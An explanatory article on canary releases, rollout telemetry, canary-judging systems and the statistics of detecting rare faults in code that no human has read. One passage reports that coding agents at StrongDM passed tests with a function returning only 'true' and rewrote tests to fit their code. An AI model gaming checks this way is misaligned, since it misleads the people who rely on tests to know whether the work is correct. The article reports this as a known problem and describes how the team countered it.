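# Staged Rollout and Production Telemetry as Safeguards for Code No Human Has Read

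## What are staged rollout and production telemetry, and why does unread code depend on them?

In a staged rollout, a team releases a software change to a small group of users or machines, checks the result, and widens the group step by step until everyone has the change. Production telemetry is the stream of measurements a system sends out while real people use it, such as the share of requests that fail or the time a page takes to load. Together, they let a team notice a bad change while it has reached only a few people, and withdraw it.

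Both practices are older than AI coding tools and exist because changes break things. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on keeping large services running, attributes the majority of Google's incidents to new program versions or new configuration. Since 2025, teams have relied on both practices more. AI agents, programs in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision, now produce changes faster than people can read them, and some teams have stopped trying. The result is unread code, meaning code that a team puts into service without any human having read the changed lines, whoever or whatever wrote it.

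### The path of a change

Suppose an online shop takes 100,000 orders a day, gives loyalty members 10% off, and accepts coupons. A member with a coupon currently gets only the larger discount, so an €80 basket with a €20 coupon costs €60. The shop decides to give members both discounts, applying the coupon first and then taking 10% off what remains. The same basket should now cost €54.

An agent writes the change in a separate copy of the code and proposes merging it into the main body of code. The change must first pass pre-merge tests, which run automatically. One test might enter the €80 basket and the €20 coupon and fail the change unless the answer is €54.

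Both the author and a colleague used to read a change before it was merged. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on the Mozilla.ai blog, observes that engineers once produced code at roughly the pace at which they could understand it, so whoever typed the new calculation had also thought it through. The colleague then read the diff, the list of changed lines, before approving it. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. In the others, reviewers taught, shared context, suggested better approaches and kept up the team's norms. At the shop, the colleague might have been the person who remembered what the marketing department had promised customers.

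In deployment, which follows the merge, an automated system builds the program and installs it on the machines that serve real customers. Release is when customers first encounter the new behaviour. It can come later than deployment if the team puts the new calculation behind a feature flag, which is a setting that the program reads while it runs. Changing the setting turns the behaviour on or off without a new deployment. The shop could deploy on Monday with the flag off and release on Wednesday by turning it on.

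On Wednesday the shop turns the flag on for 1% of customers. Engineers call this small first group the canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The team compares the canary with a control group still on the old calculation, collecting measurements for a set period called the bake time. With a bake time of one day, about 1,000 orders pass through the new code. If those orders look healthy, the shop widens the rollout to 10% of customers, then to half, then to all. Each successive group is called a ring. If the orders look bad, the shop performs a rollback, returning customers to the previous version or setting.

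Everything the team knows at this stage comes from telemetry, which has three main forms. Metrics are numbers over time, such as failed checkouts per minute. Logs are dated records of single events, and traces follow one request through the programs that handle it. Observability is how well people or programs can work out from this telemetry what the system is doing, and it depends on the question they ask. A shop that counts only failed checkouts can detect a crash at once but can hardly detect a pricing mistake, because a checkout at the wrong price still counts as successful. If a bad change causes an outage, the organisation may publish a post-incident report, its own account of the cause and the repair.

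### Why pre-merge tests miss faults

According to Google's chapter, some defects reach production whatever the team does beforehand, because test environments are never identical to production and tests probably do not cover every possible scenario.

Until deployment, a change has typically run only on inputs that its testers prepared. Real customers paste coupon codes with a stray space at the end, or leave a basket open overnight while the coupon expires. Stored data differs too. A test database holds tidy, recent accounts, whereas the real one may hold accounts of members who joined twelve years ago under a scheme that no longer exists. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. If the new calculation looks up every coupon separately, nobody will notice in a test with three baskets, but on the busiest evening of the year the lookups may queue until checkouts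 time out.

Tests also miss cases that nobody thought of. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) observes that the most common mistake in test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks, is failing to write a necessary test. The omission is hard to notice because the tests that do exist can all pass. For example, the new calculation would produce a negative price if a coupon were worth more than the basket. This does no harm as long as the shop accepts no order under €25 and issues no coupon above €20, so the defect may sit in production for months until somebody sends out a €50 coupon. A defect like this, which has no effect until particular conditions arise, is called a latent fault.

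When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose the request had read only "members should get both discounts". The agent might take 10% off first and then subtract the coupon, which brings the €80 basket to €52. Its test, based on the same reading of the request, would expect €52 and pass. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* argues that tests from the system that wrote the implementation may only validate the model's own assumptions. In production, pages would load and payments would clear, but the shop would lose €2 on every such order. This is a silent fault, a defect that does harm while the monitored measurements stay normal. Seemann classes a misapplied discount as a benign error, one the owner can correct afterwards, but the owner has to discover it first.

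A human reader would not reliably have caught any of this. Seemann acknowledges that some research ranks code review among the more effective ways to find bugs, but adds that defects still get past careful inspection. Osmani guesses that code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff. Still, someone reading the discount code can ask what happens with a €50 coupon before any customer has one, while telemetry can record the negative price only after a customer has triggered it.

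### AI-written, unreviewed and unread

People often use three descriptions of code as if they were the same. "AI-written" tells us who produced the lines. "Merged without review" tells us which step the team skipped, and "unread" tells us that no person has looked at the lines at all. The shop's discount change could arrive in any of these ways:

| How the change arrives | Did AI write it? | Did anyone or anything review it before the merge? | Has a human read the lines? |
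|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes it and a colleague reads the whole diff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A programmer types an urgent fix at night and merges it alone | No | No | Yes |
| An agent writes it, a second agent reviews it, and a manager approves the summary | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent writes it and merges it once the tests pass | Yes | No | No |
| An old script generates it from a price list and merges it | No | No | No |

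People read plenty of AI-written code. In July 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the infrastructure company HashiCorp, posted "I read the code". Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* ("Should Developers Read AI-Generated Code?", 2026) describes the post as the start of a dispute that ran for weeks. The reader may also be someone other than the person who submits the change. The programming site threedots.tech describes developers who submit an agent's work without looking at it and leave the checking to a colleague. If the colleague reads it, the code does not count as unread, even if the submitter knows little about it.

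The manager in the third row is the most confusing case. Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, holds that every change needs some form of review and a person answerable for the decision to ship it, but that the review need not involve someone reading the code line by line. He describes this arrangement at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, where an automated reviewer checks nearly every change and a person approves each merge and decides how closely to look. A change can therefore have human approval and still be unread. The line between read and unread code is also unclear. Someone who scrolls through 400 changed lines in a minute has seen them, and whether that counts as reading affects any estimate of how much code goes unread.

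Every company already runs libraries that nobody on its staff has read. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* argues that AI-written code differs in kind, because a library comes with a clear contract about what it does and roughly where it will fail, whereas an agent's new logic rests on assumptions that nobody has written down. Osmani adds that organisations could certify older code generators, but a language model does not reliably produce the same output twice, so trust has to come from the checks around it.

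### Who works without reading

By the summer of 2026 the practice had the nickname "no-look coding", which appears in the title of *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026). The most explicit version came earlier, from StrongDM, a company whose AI team builds software for managing who may use which connected services. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer and one of the team's three members, set out the team's rules on 6 February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026): people may neither write the code nor review it. In what he calls a software factory, people supply specifications, and agents write code and test it until the results converge.

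Ordinary tests failed StrongDM's team early on. Agents could pass a narrowly written test with a function consisting only of "return true", and they could rewrite a test stored beside the code to match whatever the code did. The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish and are often kept outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside testing team, since the agents writing the code cannot see how it will be evaluated. A language model then judges the runs. The team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. At the shop, if 990 of 1,000 simulated purchases ended at the price the customer had reason to expect, satisfaction would be 0.99.

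To run this many scenarios, StrongDM had agents build working imitations of outside services, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and rehearse failures that would be dangerous on the real services. The copies narrow the gap between the test environment and production but are unlikely to close it. According to Willison, the agents worked from public documentation and used popular client libraries as the standard for compatibility. A quirk of the real Okta that appears in neither source would probably be missing from the copy.

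Robert C. Martin reached a similar position by another route. His version drew far more attention because he had written *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making programs readable. On 23 July 2026 he posted that his current strategy was to read none of the code his agents wrote, because only then could he benefit from their productivity. Instead, he placed the agents under what he called "extreme constraints", including unit tests, which check small pieces of a program; acceptance tests in Gherkin, a notation close to plain English; and mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately damages the code to see whether the tests fail.

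Other developers asked him who checks the checks. According to Huxiu, he answered that agents also write the checking tools, and that he reads neither those tools nor the program's code. He does inspect the Gherkin tests and quality-assurance procedures, which describe what the program should do. He reads all of them or a sample, depending on how critical the task is, and occasionally tries the finished program by hand.

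Later reports that Martin retreated need some care. In August he was still writing that "I barely look at the code" and that reading it would slow everything down (Goldsmith, 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). In September he gave up his harness. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines a harness as everything in an AI agent except the model, and in Martin's case the word meant his set of constraints. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the post, in which Martin wrote that while he was busy getting the harness to work, the agents improved so much that the need for it was "obviated", and perhaps the need for any but the most liberal harness. The post as Fowler quotes it does not announce a return to reading. If Martin acted on it, his code now passes through fewer checks before release than it did in July, with no extra reading to make up for them.

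Less famous developers work the same way but rely on different safeguards. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, bases his confidence on an up-to-date specification and on tests that the agent derives from it before writing any code. Martin has little patience for that much planning. *The $1 House Still Needs a Site Survey* (Reehals, 2026) reports Martin's analogy of a house where any change costs a dollar, so nobody would pay an architect to perfect the plan when they could walk through the building and move the stairs.

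Nearly everything on these lists, including StrongDM's scenarios and imitation services, Martin's constraints and Bouchery's specification, acts before release. Staged rollout and telemetry act afterwards, when the crude errors should mostly be gone. The remaining faults will tend to arise in situations that nobody described in a scenario or a test, and the people choosing which metrics to watch may well have overlooked the same situations. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* nevertheless argues that if engineers cannot reason about every line, safety has to come from observability, feature flags, staged rollouts and rollback. The speed of agents adds to the pressure to rely on these safeguards. Fowler warns in the *Fragments* of 20 November 2026 that people who cannot keep up with their agents are tempted to lose sight of what the agents are doing.

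Which faults in unread code will a staged rollout and telemetry reveal while the damage is still small and reversible, and which will they miss? Given those limits, when is it acceptable to find errors in production instead of understanding the code before deployment?

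## How does a canary release decide whether a new version is healthy?

In a canary release, the team checks whether the canary, which runs the new version, does noticeably worse than a control group running the old version over the same period. This doesn't require anyone to understand the changed code, which makes the method attractive to teams that ship unread code. The reliability of the result depends on how closely the two groups match and which measurements the team chooses.

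### Running the comparison

The team first chooses the canary group. The online shop could pick 1% of its customers at random. Its own staff would be a poor choice, since they may shop differently from everyone else. Google advises making the group large enough, and running the canary long enough, to cover the variety of requests the whole service receives. A canary needs little traffic if a service's requests are all alike, but the shop's canary needs more because baskets, coupons and payment methods differ. It should also include a busy hour, when faults that depend on load can appear. For slow jobs such as video encoding, the canary has to last at least as long as one job.

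The more often a team releases, the less time it has to bake each canary. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's measurements, so a team that releases 20 times a day can give each canary at most 72 minutes. AI agents reduce that time further by increasing the number of changes. The team can shorten the bake time or bundle several changes into one release, but a bad result from a bundled release doesn't show which change caused it.

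*Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes a control group made of newly started copies of the old version. The team starts new copies of both versions together, typically three of each, and leaves the existing servers alone. This is more careful than using the existing servers as the control, because how long a program has been running affects its performance. A program that has run for three weeks has filled its cache, a store of recent answers, and so responds quickly, while a newly started program has an empty cache and is slow for a while, whichever version it is. Comparing a new canary with old servers could therefore make a harmless change look like a slowdown. It could also hide a defect. A program that gradually uses up memory gets worse with age, so a fresh canary may look healthier than the old servers even if the new version has the same problem.

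Comparing the service before and after a change is riskier still, because most measurements change over time even without a release. In Google's example, a team that releases on a Monday may end up comparing a working day with a weekend. If the shop deployed a new version at noon, just as a newsletter went out, the newsletter could double the traffic and slow every checkout. A team that compared the afternoon with the morning would blame the new version, but with a control group it would see that checkouts had slowed on both versions.

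The new version can still be at fault when both groups slow down together. The canary and control groups usually share databases and networks, so a canary that floods the database with lookups can slow both groups, leaving little difference between them. Google therefore recommends also checking absolute targets, such as a 99.9% success rate for checkouts.

Google suggests comparing a few metrics, perhaps no more than a dozen, which the team ranks by how well they indicate problems users would notice. For a web service these are likely to be failed requests and response time. Processor use is a weaker choice because it can rise without affecting users, and operators may respond to repeated false alarms by ignoring the canary or switching it off. The team also has to decide how much difference to accept on each metric, which should be small enough to catch bad versions but large enough to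 let harmless ones pass.

The team must measure the new and old versions separately. In Google's worked example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is then 1%, which may look like ordinary noise, but splitting the figures by version makes the fault obvious. The time window also matters, because an hourly error rate for a 30-minute canary includes errors from before the canary began.

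At the end of the bake time, the team widens the rollout, holds it while somebody investigates, or rolls it back. Google suggests relying on the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests, while the group is small, and adding less clear-cut metrics later. Companies widen rollouts at very different speeds. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Rollback Is the Product* that the hosting company Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users at six hours a stage, whereas Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to deploy everywhere.

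People easily confuse canaries with related techniques. A canary is only the first ring of a staged rollout. In a blue-green deployment, the team keeps two complete copies of the service and switches traffic from the old version to the new, which makes reversal easy but normally allows only a before-and-after comparison. With shadow traffic, the team sends copies of real requests to the new version and discards its responses. An A/B test splits users between versions as a canary does, but its purpose is to find out which version better serves a goal, such as increasing sales, whereas a canary is used to detect damage.

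### Kayenta: a test for each metric, then a score

Nobody at a large company can compare hundreds of graphs for every release. Google and Netflix published Kayenta in 2018 as an open-source successor to Netflix's internal canary system. It runs inside Spinnaker, a tool that automates deployments. For each metric a team has chosen, Kayenta fetches one series of readings from the canary and another from the control group, then passes both to a program called the judge.

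Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default judge, which applies the Mann-Whitney U test. The test pairs every canary reading with every control reading and counts how often the canary's is higher. Suppose the canary's response times are 210, 220 and 230 milliseconds and the control's are 200, 205 and 215. The canary is slower in eight of the nine pairs. With so few readings, luck alone would make the canary look at least that slow one time in ten, so the result falls well short of the 98% confidence that the judge requires. Changing the 230 to a freak reading of 9,000 would not affect the result, because the test uses only the order of the readings and not their exact size.

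The judge labels a metric "High" or "Low" only if it passes three checks:

1. The judge calculates a 98% confidence interval for the difference between the groups. The whole interval must lie outside a band around zero, which extends a quarter of the estimated difference in each direction. If the canary seems to be 40 milliseconds slower, the interval must lie entirely above 10 milliseconds.
2. The difference must exceed a limit set by the team, for example a 20% increase in the average.
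3. The difference must go in a direction that the team cares about. The shop would not want to reject a version for being faster.

A metric gets the label "Pass" when the judge finds no clear difference between the old and new versions, which is weaker than showing that there is none. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23% against a limit of 20%, but the metric still passes because the readings vary too much for a confident judgment.

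The judge then combines the labels into a score from 0 to 100. Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. Suppose the shop gives four error metrics a combined weight of 60 and four speed metrics a combined weight of 40. If every metric passes except one speed metric labeled High, the groups score 100 and 75, and the overall score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 90. If the shop's team has set the thresholds at 95 for success and 75 for a marginal result, then 90 is marginal, and Kayenta can ask a person to decide. A success continues the rollout, and a failure triggers a rollback.

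Averaging metrics into one score can hide a serious fault when most of the metrics are healthy. A team can therefore mark a metric as critical, so that the whole score drops to zero if that metric worsens beyond a set limit. If the limit is 50%, for example, a clear 60% slowdown fails the canary regardless of the other metrics.

By default, the judge leaves metrics without readings out of the score, and a group of metrics with no readings effectively scores 100. The canary fails automatically only if at least half of all its metrics lack data. Suppose an agent's change accidentally removes the code that reports failed payments. The canary could pass under the default settings because the judge would ignore the missing metric. For metrics that should always have data, Spinnaker recommends a stricter setting that counts missing data as a failure, but someone has to remember to turn it on.

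Setting up one such judge, Kayenta, took Pinterest about a year, according to Menezes (2019). The company had planned six months for two or three full-time staff, but there were delays. The work included writing its own connection between Kayenta and its metrics store.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal Google system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returned only "pass" or "fail". One failed check failed the canary, unless past rollouts suggested that the failure was normal for that program. Learning from past rollouts spared users from tuning statistical tests, but if a team kept retrying a rollout with a dangerous anomaly, the system eventually treated the anomaly as normal. An agent told to retry until the rollout succeeds could cause the same problem. People also overrode the system's results, and some pushed broken releases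 that it had failed.

Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the service probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a post-incident report. They also found noticeably more such reports among groups that did not use it, though those groups may have differed in other ways. They say the benefit is very hard to measure because nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been.

### Gandalf: finding the rollout behind a failure

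A canary comparison is simplest when only one change is under way. In 2018 Microsoft's Azure cloud had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters, or groups of machines, received several on the same day. If a machine crashed, the cause might have been any recent update or failing hardware. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to find the cause. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* lists this system with three other safeguards: tests before deployment, a staged rollout policy, and local watchdog programs.

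Gandalf first groups similar error messages into types of fault and forecasts how often each type should occur, using the past 30 days. It investigates when the actual count departs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations. Each fault on a machine then counts as a vote against every component that the machine had recently updated, and as a veto in favour of any component it updated soon afterwards, since a later update cannot have caused an earlier fault. Gandalf adds up the votes and vetoes across all machines and calculates a blame score for each component:

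score = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Here Pᵢ is the number of votes in period i after the update, and B is the number of vetoes. The four periods are the first hour, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours and the whole time since the update. Their weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after an update count most. If 40 faults follow an update in one period and 2 precede it, the fraction is 39/3, or 13, and its logarithm adds to the blame. If 35 precede it instead, the fraction is 6/36, and its logarithm is negative and lowers the blame, because the fault was evidently common already.

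Gandalf also checks where the faults occurred, because timing alone would still flag many harmless updates. It rules out a component unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault showed it during that component's rollout. It then attributes the fault to the remaining component with the highest score, which decreases as the rollout ages. A classifier that Microsoft trained on past cases decides whether to stop the rollout, based on how many clusters, machines and customers the fault has affected. A fast version of the analysis covers the hour before and after each update and takes about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

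Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in eight months in software on the machines that host customers' programs, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. Precision is the share of alarms that were right. Recall is normally the share of bad rollouts that the system caught, but here 100% recall means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. A smaller fault that got through would not have lowered the figure.

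For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 2 of which were false, so its precision was 94.9%. It caught 37 real problems and missed 2, so its recall, by the usual definition, was also 94.9%. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, which is what you get if you count the 2 misses against all of the roughly 1,200 rollouts, most of which had no problems.

Both misses came from poor telemetry. In one case the logs were incomplete, and in the other the faulty component reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error. Gandalf could also attribute a failure to the wrong update. One faulty update deleted an important folder without immediate effect, and Gandalf flagged a later update that tried to use the folder.

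In another case, Gandalf correctly stopped an update to the service that allocates computing power, but the responsible team thought the failures were unrelated to the update and had the release manager override the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found the defect. The engineers had dismissed the first alarm based on their experience with the component. A team that has never read its code has less basis for dismissing an alarm, whether the alarm is real or false.

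### What a rollback count leaves out

According to paddo, Stripe deployed its payments interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%), while reliability stayed above 99.999%.

At Stripe, according to Rao's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter*, a change first goes through about 1.4 million tests and a trial with artificial traffic. It then goes to a single production machine, followed by 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of real traffic, with pauses between stages. Automated checks cover 55,000 metrics, and if they detect an anomaly, the system withdraws the machines running the new code and sends their traffic to machines running an older version. Rao also reports about 400 deployments a day to one of the company's core services. That is far more than 5,978 a year, so the two figures must count different things.

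Stripe monitors 55,000 metrics, far more than the dozen Google recommends, so false alarms are a serious concern. If each metric had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a flawless release would trigger 550 on average. Stripe must therefore require either much stronger evidence from any single metric or agreement among several before it withdraws a version.

The 1,100 rollbacks do not show how well canary checks work. The count would be the same whether 100 or 900 of those versions were fine, and as paddo points out, Stripe never said how many were false alarms. The count also leaves out bad versions that passed. The high reliability figure suggests that few of them caused long outages, but a service can be available 99.999% of the time and still charge some customers the wrong amount.

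Microsoft could report precision for Gandalf because its engineers investigated the alarms. A team can also estimate its false alarm rate by running the old version as both canary and control, since any alarm is then false.

### Letting AI agents make the decision

Kayenta's judge can use only the metrics that a team chose in advance. A language model could also read the logs and might detect, for example, that loyalty members had started paying the wrong price. It could then explain the suspected problem to a team that does not know the code.

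*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes that an agent read the canary's metrics, logs and traces, then recommend promoting the version, pausing, rolling back or reducing its traffic. The agent gives its reasons and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A separate program then applies fixed rules, which let the agent roll back a canary without human approval if its confidence exceeds 0.8 and forbid promotion if the new version's error rate is more than 2% above the old one's.

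The agent gains authority in four steps. At the first step it only makes recommendations, and at the second it acts with human approval. At the third it may act alone within narrow limits, such as rolling back a canary that receives no more than 20% of the traffic. It may promote versions by itself only at the fourth step, which requires a 95% success rate over 100 deployments with no rule violations. At that step it is continuously audited, and people can switch it off.

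The evidence for the proposal is thin. Baqar and colleagues describe an eight-week trial on a web dashboard with about 5,000 simultaneous sessions, but they call the results "representative" and partly simulated. The figures also differ between the results table and the text. The share of changes that caused failures falls from 8.5% to 5.9% in the table, but from 9.8% to 6.1% in the text. The agents' decisions matched expert judgement 85.2% of the time according to the table and 87.5% according to the text, so they differed from the experts at least one time in eight.

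The trial also stopped at the third step, so it did not test agents with authority to promote versions on their own. The baseline was people approving releases by hand, so some or all of the improvement might have come simply from automating the decision, which Kayenta can do without a language model. The agents used models based on Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

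A single accuracy figure also combines needless rollbacks, which waste some of the team's time, with wrong promotions, which expose every user to the fault. Baqar and colleagues propose measuring the two separately but report only the combined accuracy. They also suggest replaying at least 100 past incidents to see what an agent would have decided. A team could run both the agent and a statistical judge on those incidents and a sample of healthy rollouts to find out whether the agent catches faults that the rank test misses, and how many good versions the agent would reject.

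## How much does a period of healthy running prove?

A healthy canary puts an upper limit on how often the new version fails. The limit gets lower as the canary handles more requests, but it never reaches zero. Rare faults take so many requests to find that most teams will replace the version long before they could find them.

### Detecting a rare fault

Suppose a million customers visit the online shop each day and make ten requests each, counting page views, searches and payments. The canary receives 1% of these 10 million requests, or 100,000. The new version has a fault that makes one request in 100,000 fail.

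If each request fails with probability p, the chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure during the day is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

The fault will probably occur during the canary, but the team may not notice it. Suppose 0.1% of requests fail even on the old version, because connections drop and cards expire. The canary group then has about 100 errors a day, a count that varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, and the fault adds an average of one more.

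To find out how much traffic would reveal the fault, the team has to choose two error rates. A common choice is to accept a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical versions and to demand an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of the old and new versions, with n requests in each group. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the observed difference, is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). The 5% limit means raising an alarm only when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of crossing that line, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

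n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a new version that doubles the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 23,500 requests per group, or less than six hours of canary traffic. The rare fault raises the rate only from 0.1% to 0.101%, so n is about 157 million, which takes over four years to collect at 100,000 requests a day. The formula squares the difference in error rates, so detecting a difference a hundred times smaller takes thousands of times more traffic. Using the other 99% of the service as the control group would only cut the wait to a little over two years.

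After full release the same fault would hit about 100 requests a day, among some 10,000 ordinary errors.

Counting errors by type helps far more than waiting. If the fault produces an error message that the old version never produced, there is no background rate to compare against, so a single occurrence is enough to raise suspicion. The team then has a 63% chance of seeing the message within one day and a 95% chance within three days.

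### What a clean run rules out

The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. The team solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The table applies both calculations to the shop, for a kind of failure the old version never has. The shortest period is the 72 minutes available to a team that releases 20 times a day.

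| Length of canary | Requests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault | Upper bound if nothing fails | Failures a day this allows after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | 5,000 | 5% | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| One day | 100,000 | 63% | 0.003% | 300 |
| One week | 700,000 | 99.9% | 0.0004% | 43 |

These figures assume that each request fails independently of the others, which is often untrue of real faults. Suppose the discount code fails only for ten customers, who joined under an old membership scheme. They make ten requests each per day, so the overall failure rate is still one in 100,000. But a canary made up of 1% of customers has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten, and if it includes none, even a month of running won't reveal the fault. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*,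 examined the independence assumption for a nuclear plant's protection system and found that it can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to get through long testing without a failure. Choosing a new canary group for each release would at least stop the same customers from being left out every time.

### False alarms from many metrics and repeated looks

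The 5% false alarm rate applies to one metric examined once. A team that checks 12 independent metrics at that level will get at least one false alarm in 46% of harmless releases (1 − 0.95¹²). The team can divide the 5% among the metrics, but each test then requires stronger evidence, so detecting a doubled error rate takes about 41,000 requests per group instead of 23,500.

Testing one metric repeatedly has a similar effect, because each test is another opportunity for a chance difference to be large enough to trigger an alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran a Kayenta test designed for a single use, hoping to catch faults early. The researchers simulated 100 canaries in which both versions were identical and ran a test after every new pair of observations,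 up to 5,000 per group. The Mann-Whitney test, which Kayenta uses, raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 simulations. Another standard test, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, did so in 64.

A sequential test solves this by keeping the total chance of a false alarm below the chosen level however often anyone looks. Lindon and colleagues draw a band of uncertainty around each version's whole distribution of readings, wide enough to stay valid throughout the canary, and raise an alarm when the two bands separate. Their test raised no false alarms in the same simulations. By their formulas, the band after 5,000 observations is about twice as wide as one meant for a single look, so establishing a small difference takes roughly four times as much data.

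In return, the team can stop a bad canary as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In another, the test took 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more in both cases. Netflix has a lot of traffic, though, and Lindon and colleagues note that a metric from a rarely used device takes much longer to give a clear result.

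Their method can also end a canary once there is enough evidence that any difference between the groups is smaller than a tolerance the developer sets. This is a stronger result than a "Pass" from Kayenta, but it requires a lot of data. To show that the share of videos starting within any given time differs by less than one percentage point, even a test that checks the data only once needs about 350,000 observations per group.

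No test can count failures that have not appeared yet. For example, a customer charged the wrong price may complain only when the card statement arrives. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) extends sequential methods to outcomes that arrive late, where the new version may change both whether something happens and when. Its estimates cover only what would have happened up to the present. They do not forecast later outcomes, because the version that looks better today may look worse next week.

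*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes health checks that every code and configuration change must pass on its way into production. A check can be switched off for the smallest canary groups, which have too little traffic to support a conclusion. Some faults appear only after hours of traffic, while other deployments wait in the queue. To reduce false alarms, Meta began labelling each alarm as true or false and let owners test a revised check on 30 days of past data. Within a year, the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. The paper warns against pursuing a lower rate alone, because a check loose enough never to raise an alarm would miss every fault.

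### The limit for critical software

A shop may be able to tolerate 300 failures a day. Aircraft controls have to meet far stricter targets, and two papers from 1993 showed that operation alone cannot demonstrate that software meets them. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

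In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would require far more than one failure.

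They then asked whether repairing each failure as it appears would reach the target sooner, which is roughly what a team does when it finds errors in production. They used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Assuming the trend continued, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that remain after each repair are rarer than the ones already found, so each takes longer to appear.

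Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failure can give it only about an even chance of running another t hours without failure. More generally, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of m further successes after n successes is about n/(n + m). The shop's canary handles 100,000 requests in a day, and the next ring, with 10% of customers, handles a million. After a clean day in the canary, the next ring's chance of a clean day is only 100,000/1,100,000, or about 9%.

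Butler and Finelli were considering systems so expensive that nobody could afford to test more than about ten copies. Software running on ten million phones accumulates a billion hours in just over four days. But those hours all come from the same four days, so they cannot reveal a fault that appears only at the end of a month. The software must also already be on every phone, so a staged rollout can no longer limit how many users a fault reaches.

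### Adding what the team knew beforehand

These results apply when we know only that the program has run without failure. Engineers usually also have test results, a record of similar projects and perhaps a proof that some part is correct. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the operating record, but the answer may depend heavily on the prior beliefs they start with.

A small doubt about the prior evidence can account for most of the estimated risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of engineers who are 90% sure that a system has a 1-in-10-million chance of a mishap per mission, with a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the doubt. Running the system without a mishap can greatly reduce this kind of doubt. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the system would have only a 5% chance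 of completing 300 missions without a mishap, so such a run reduces the 10% doubt to about 0.5%. Similarly, a short canary run can rule out a grossly broken version.

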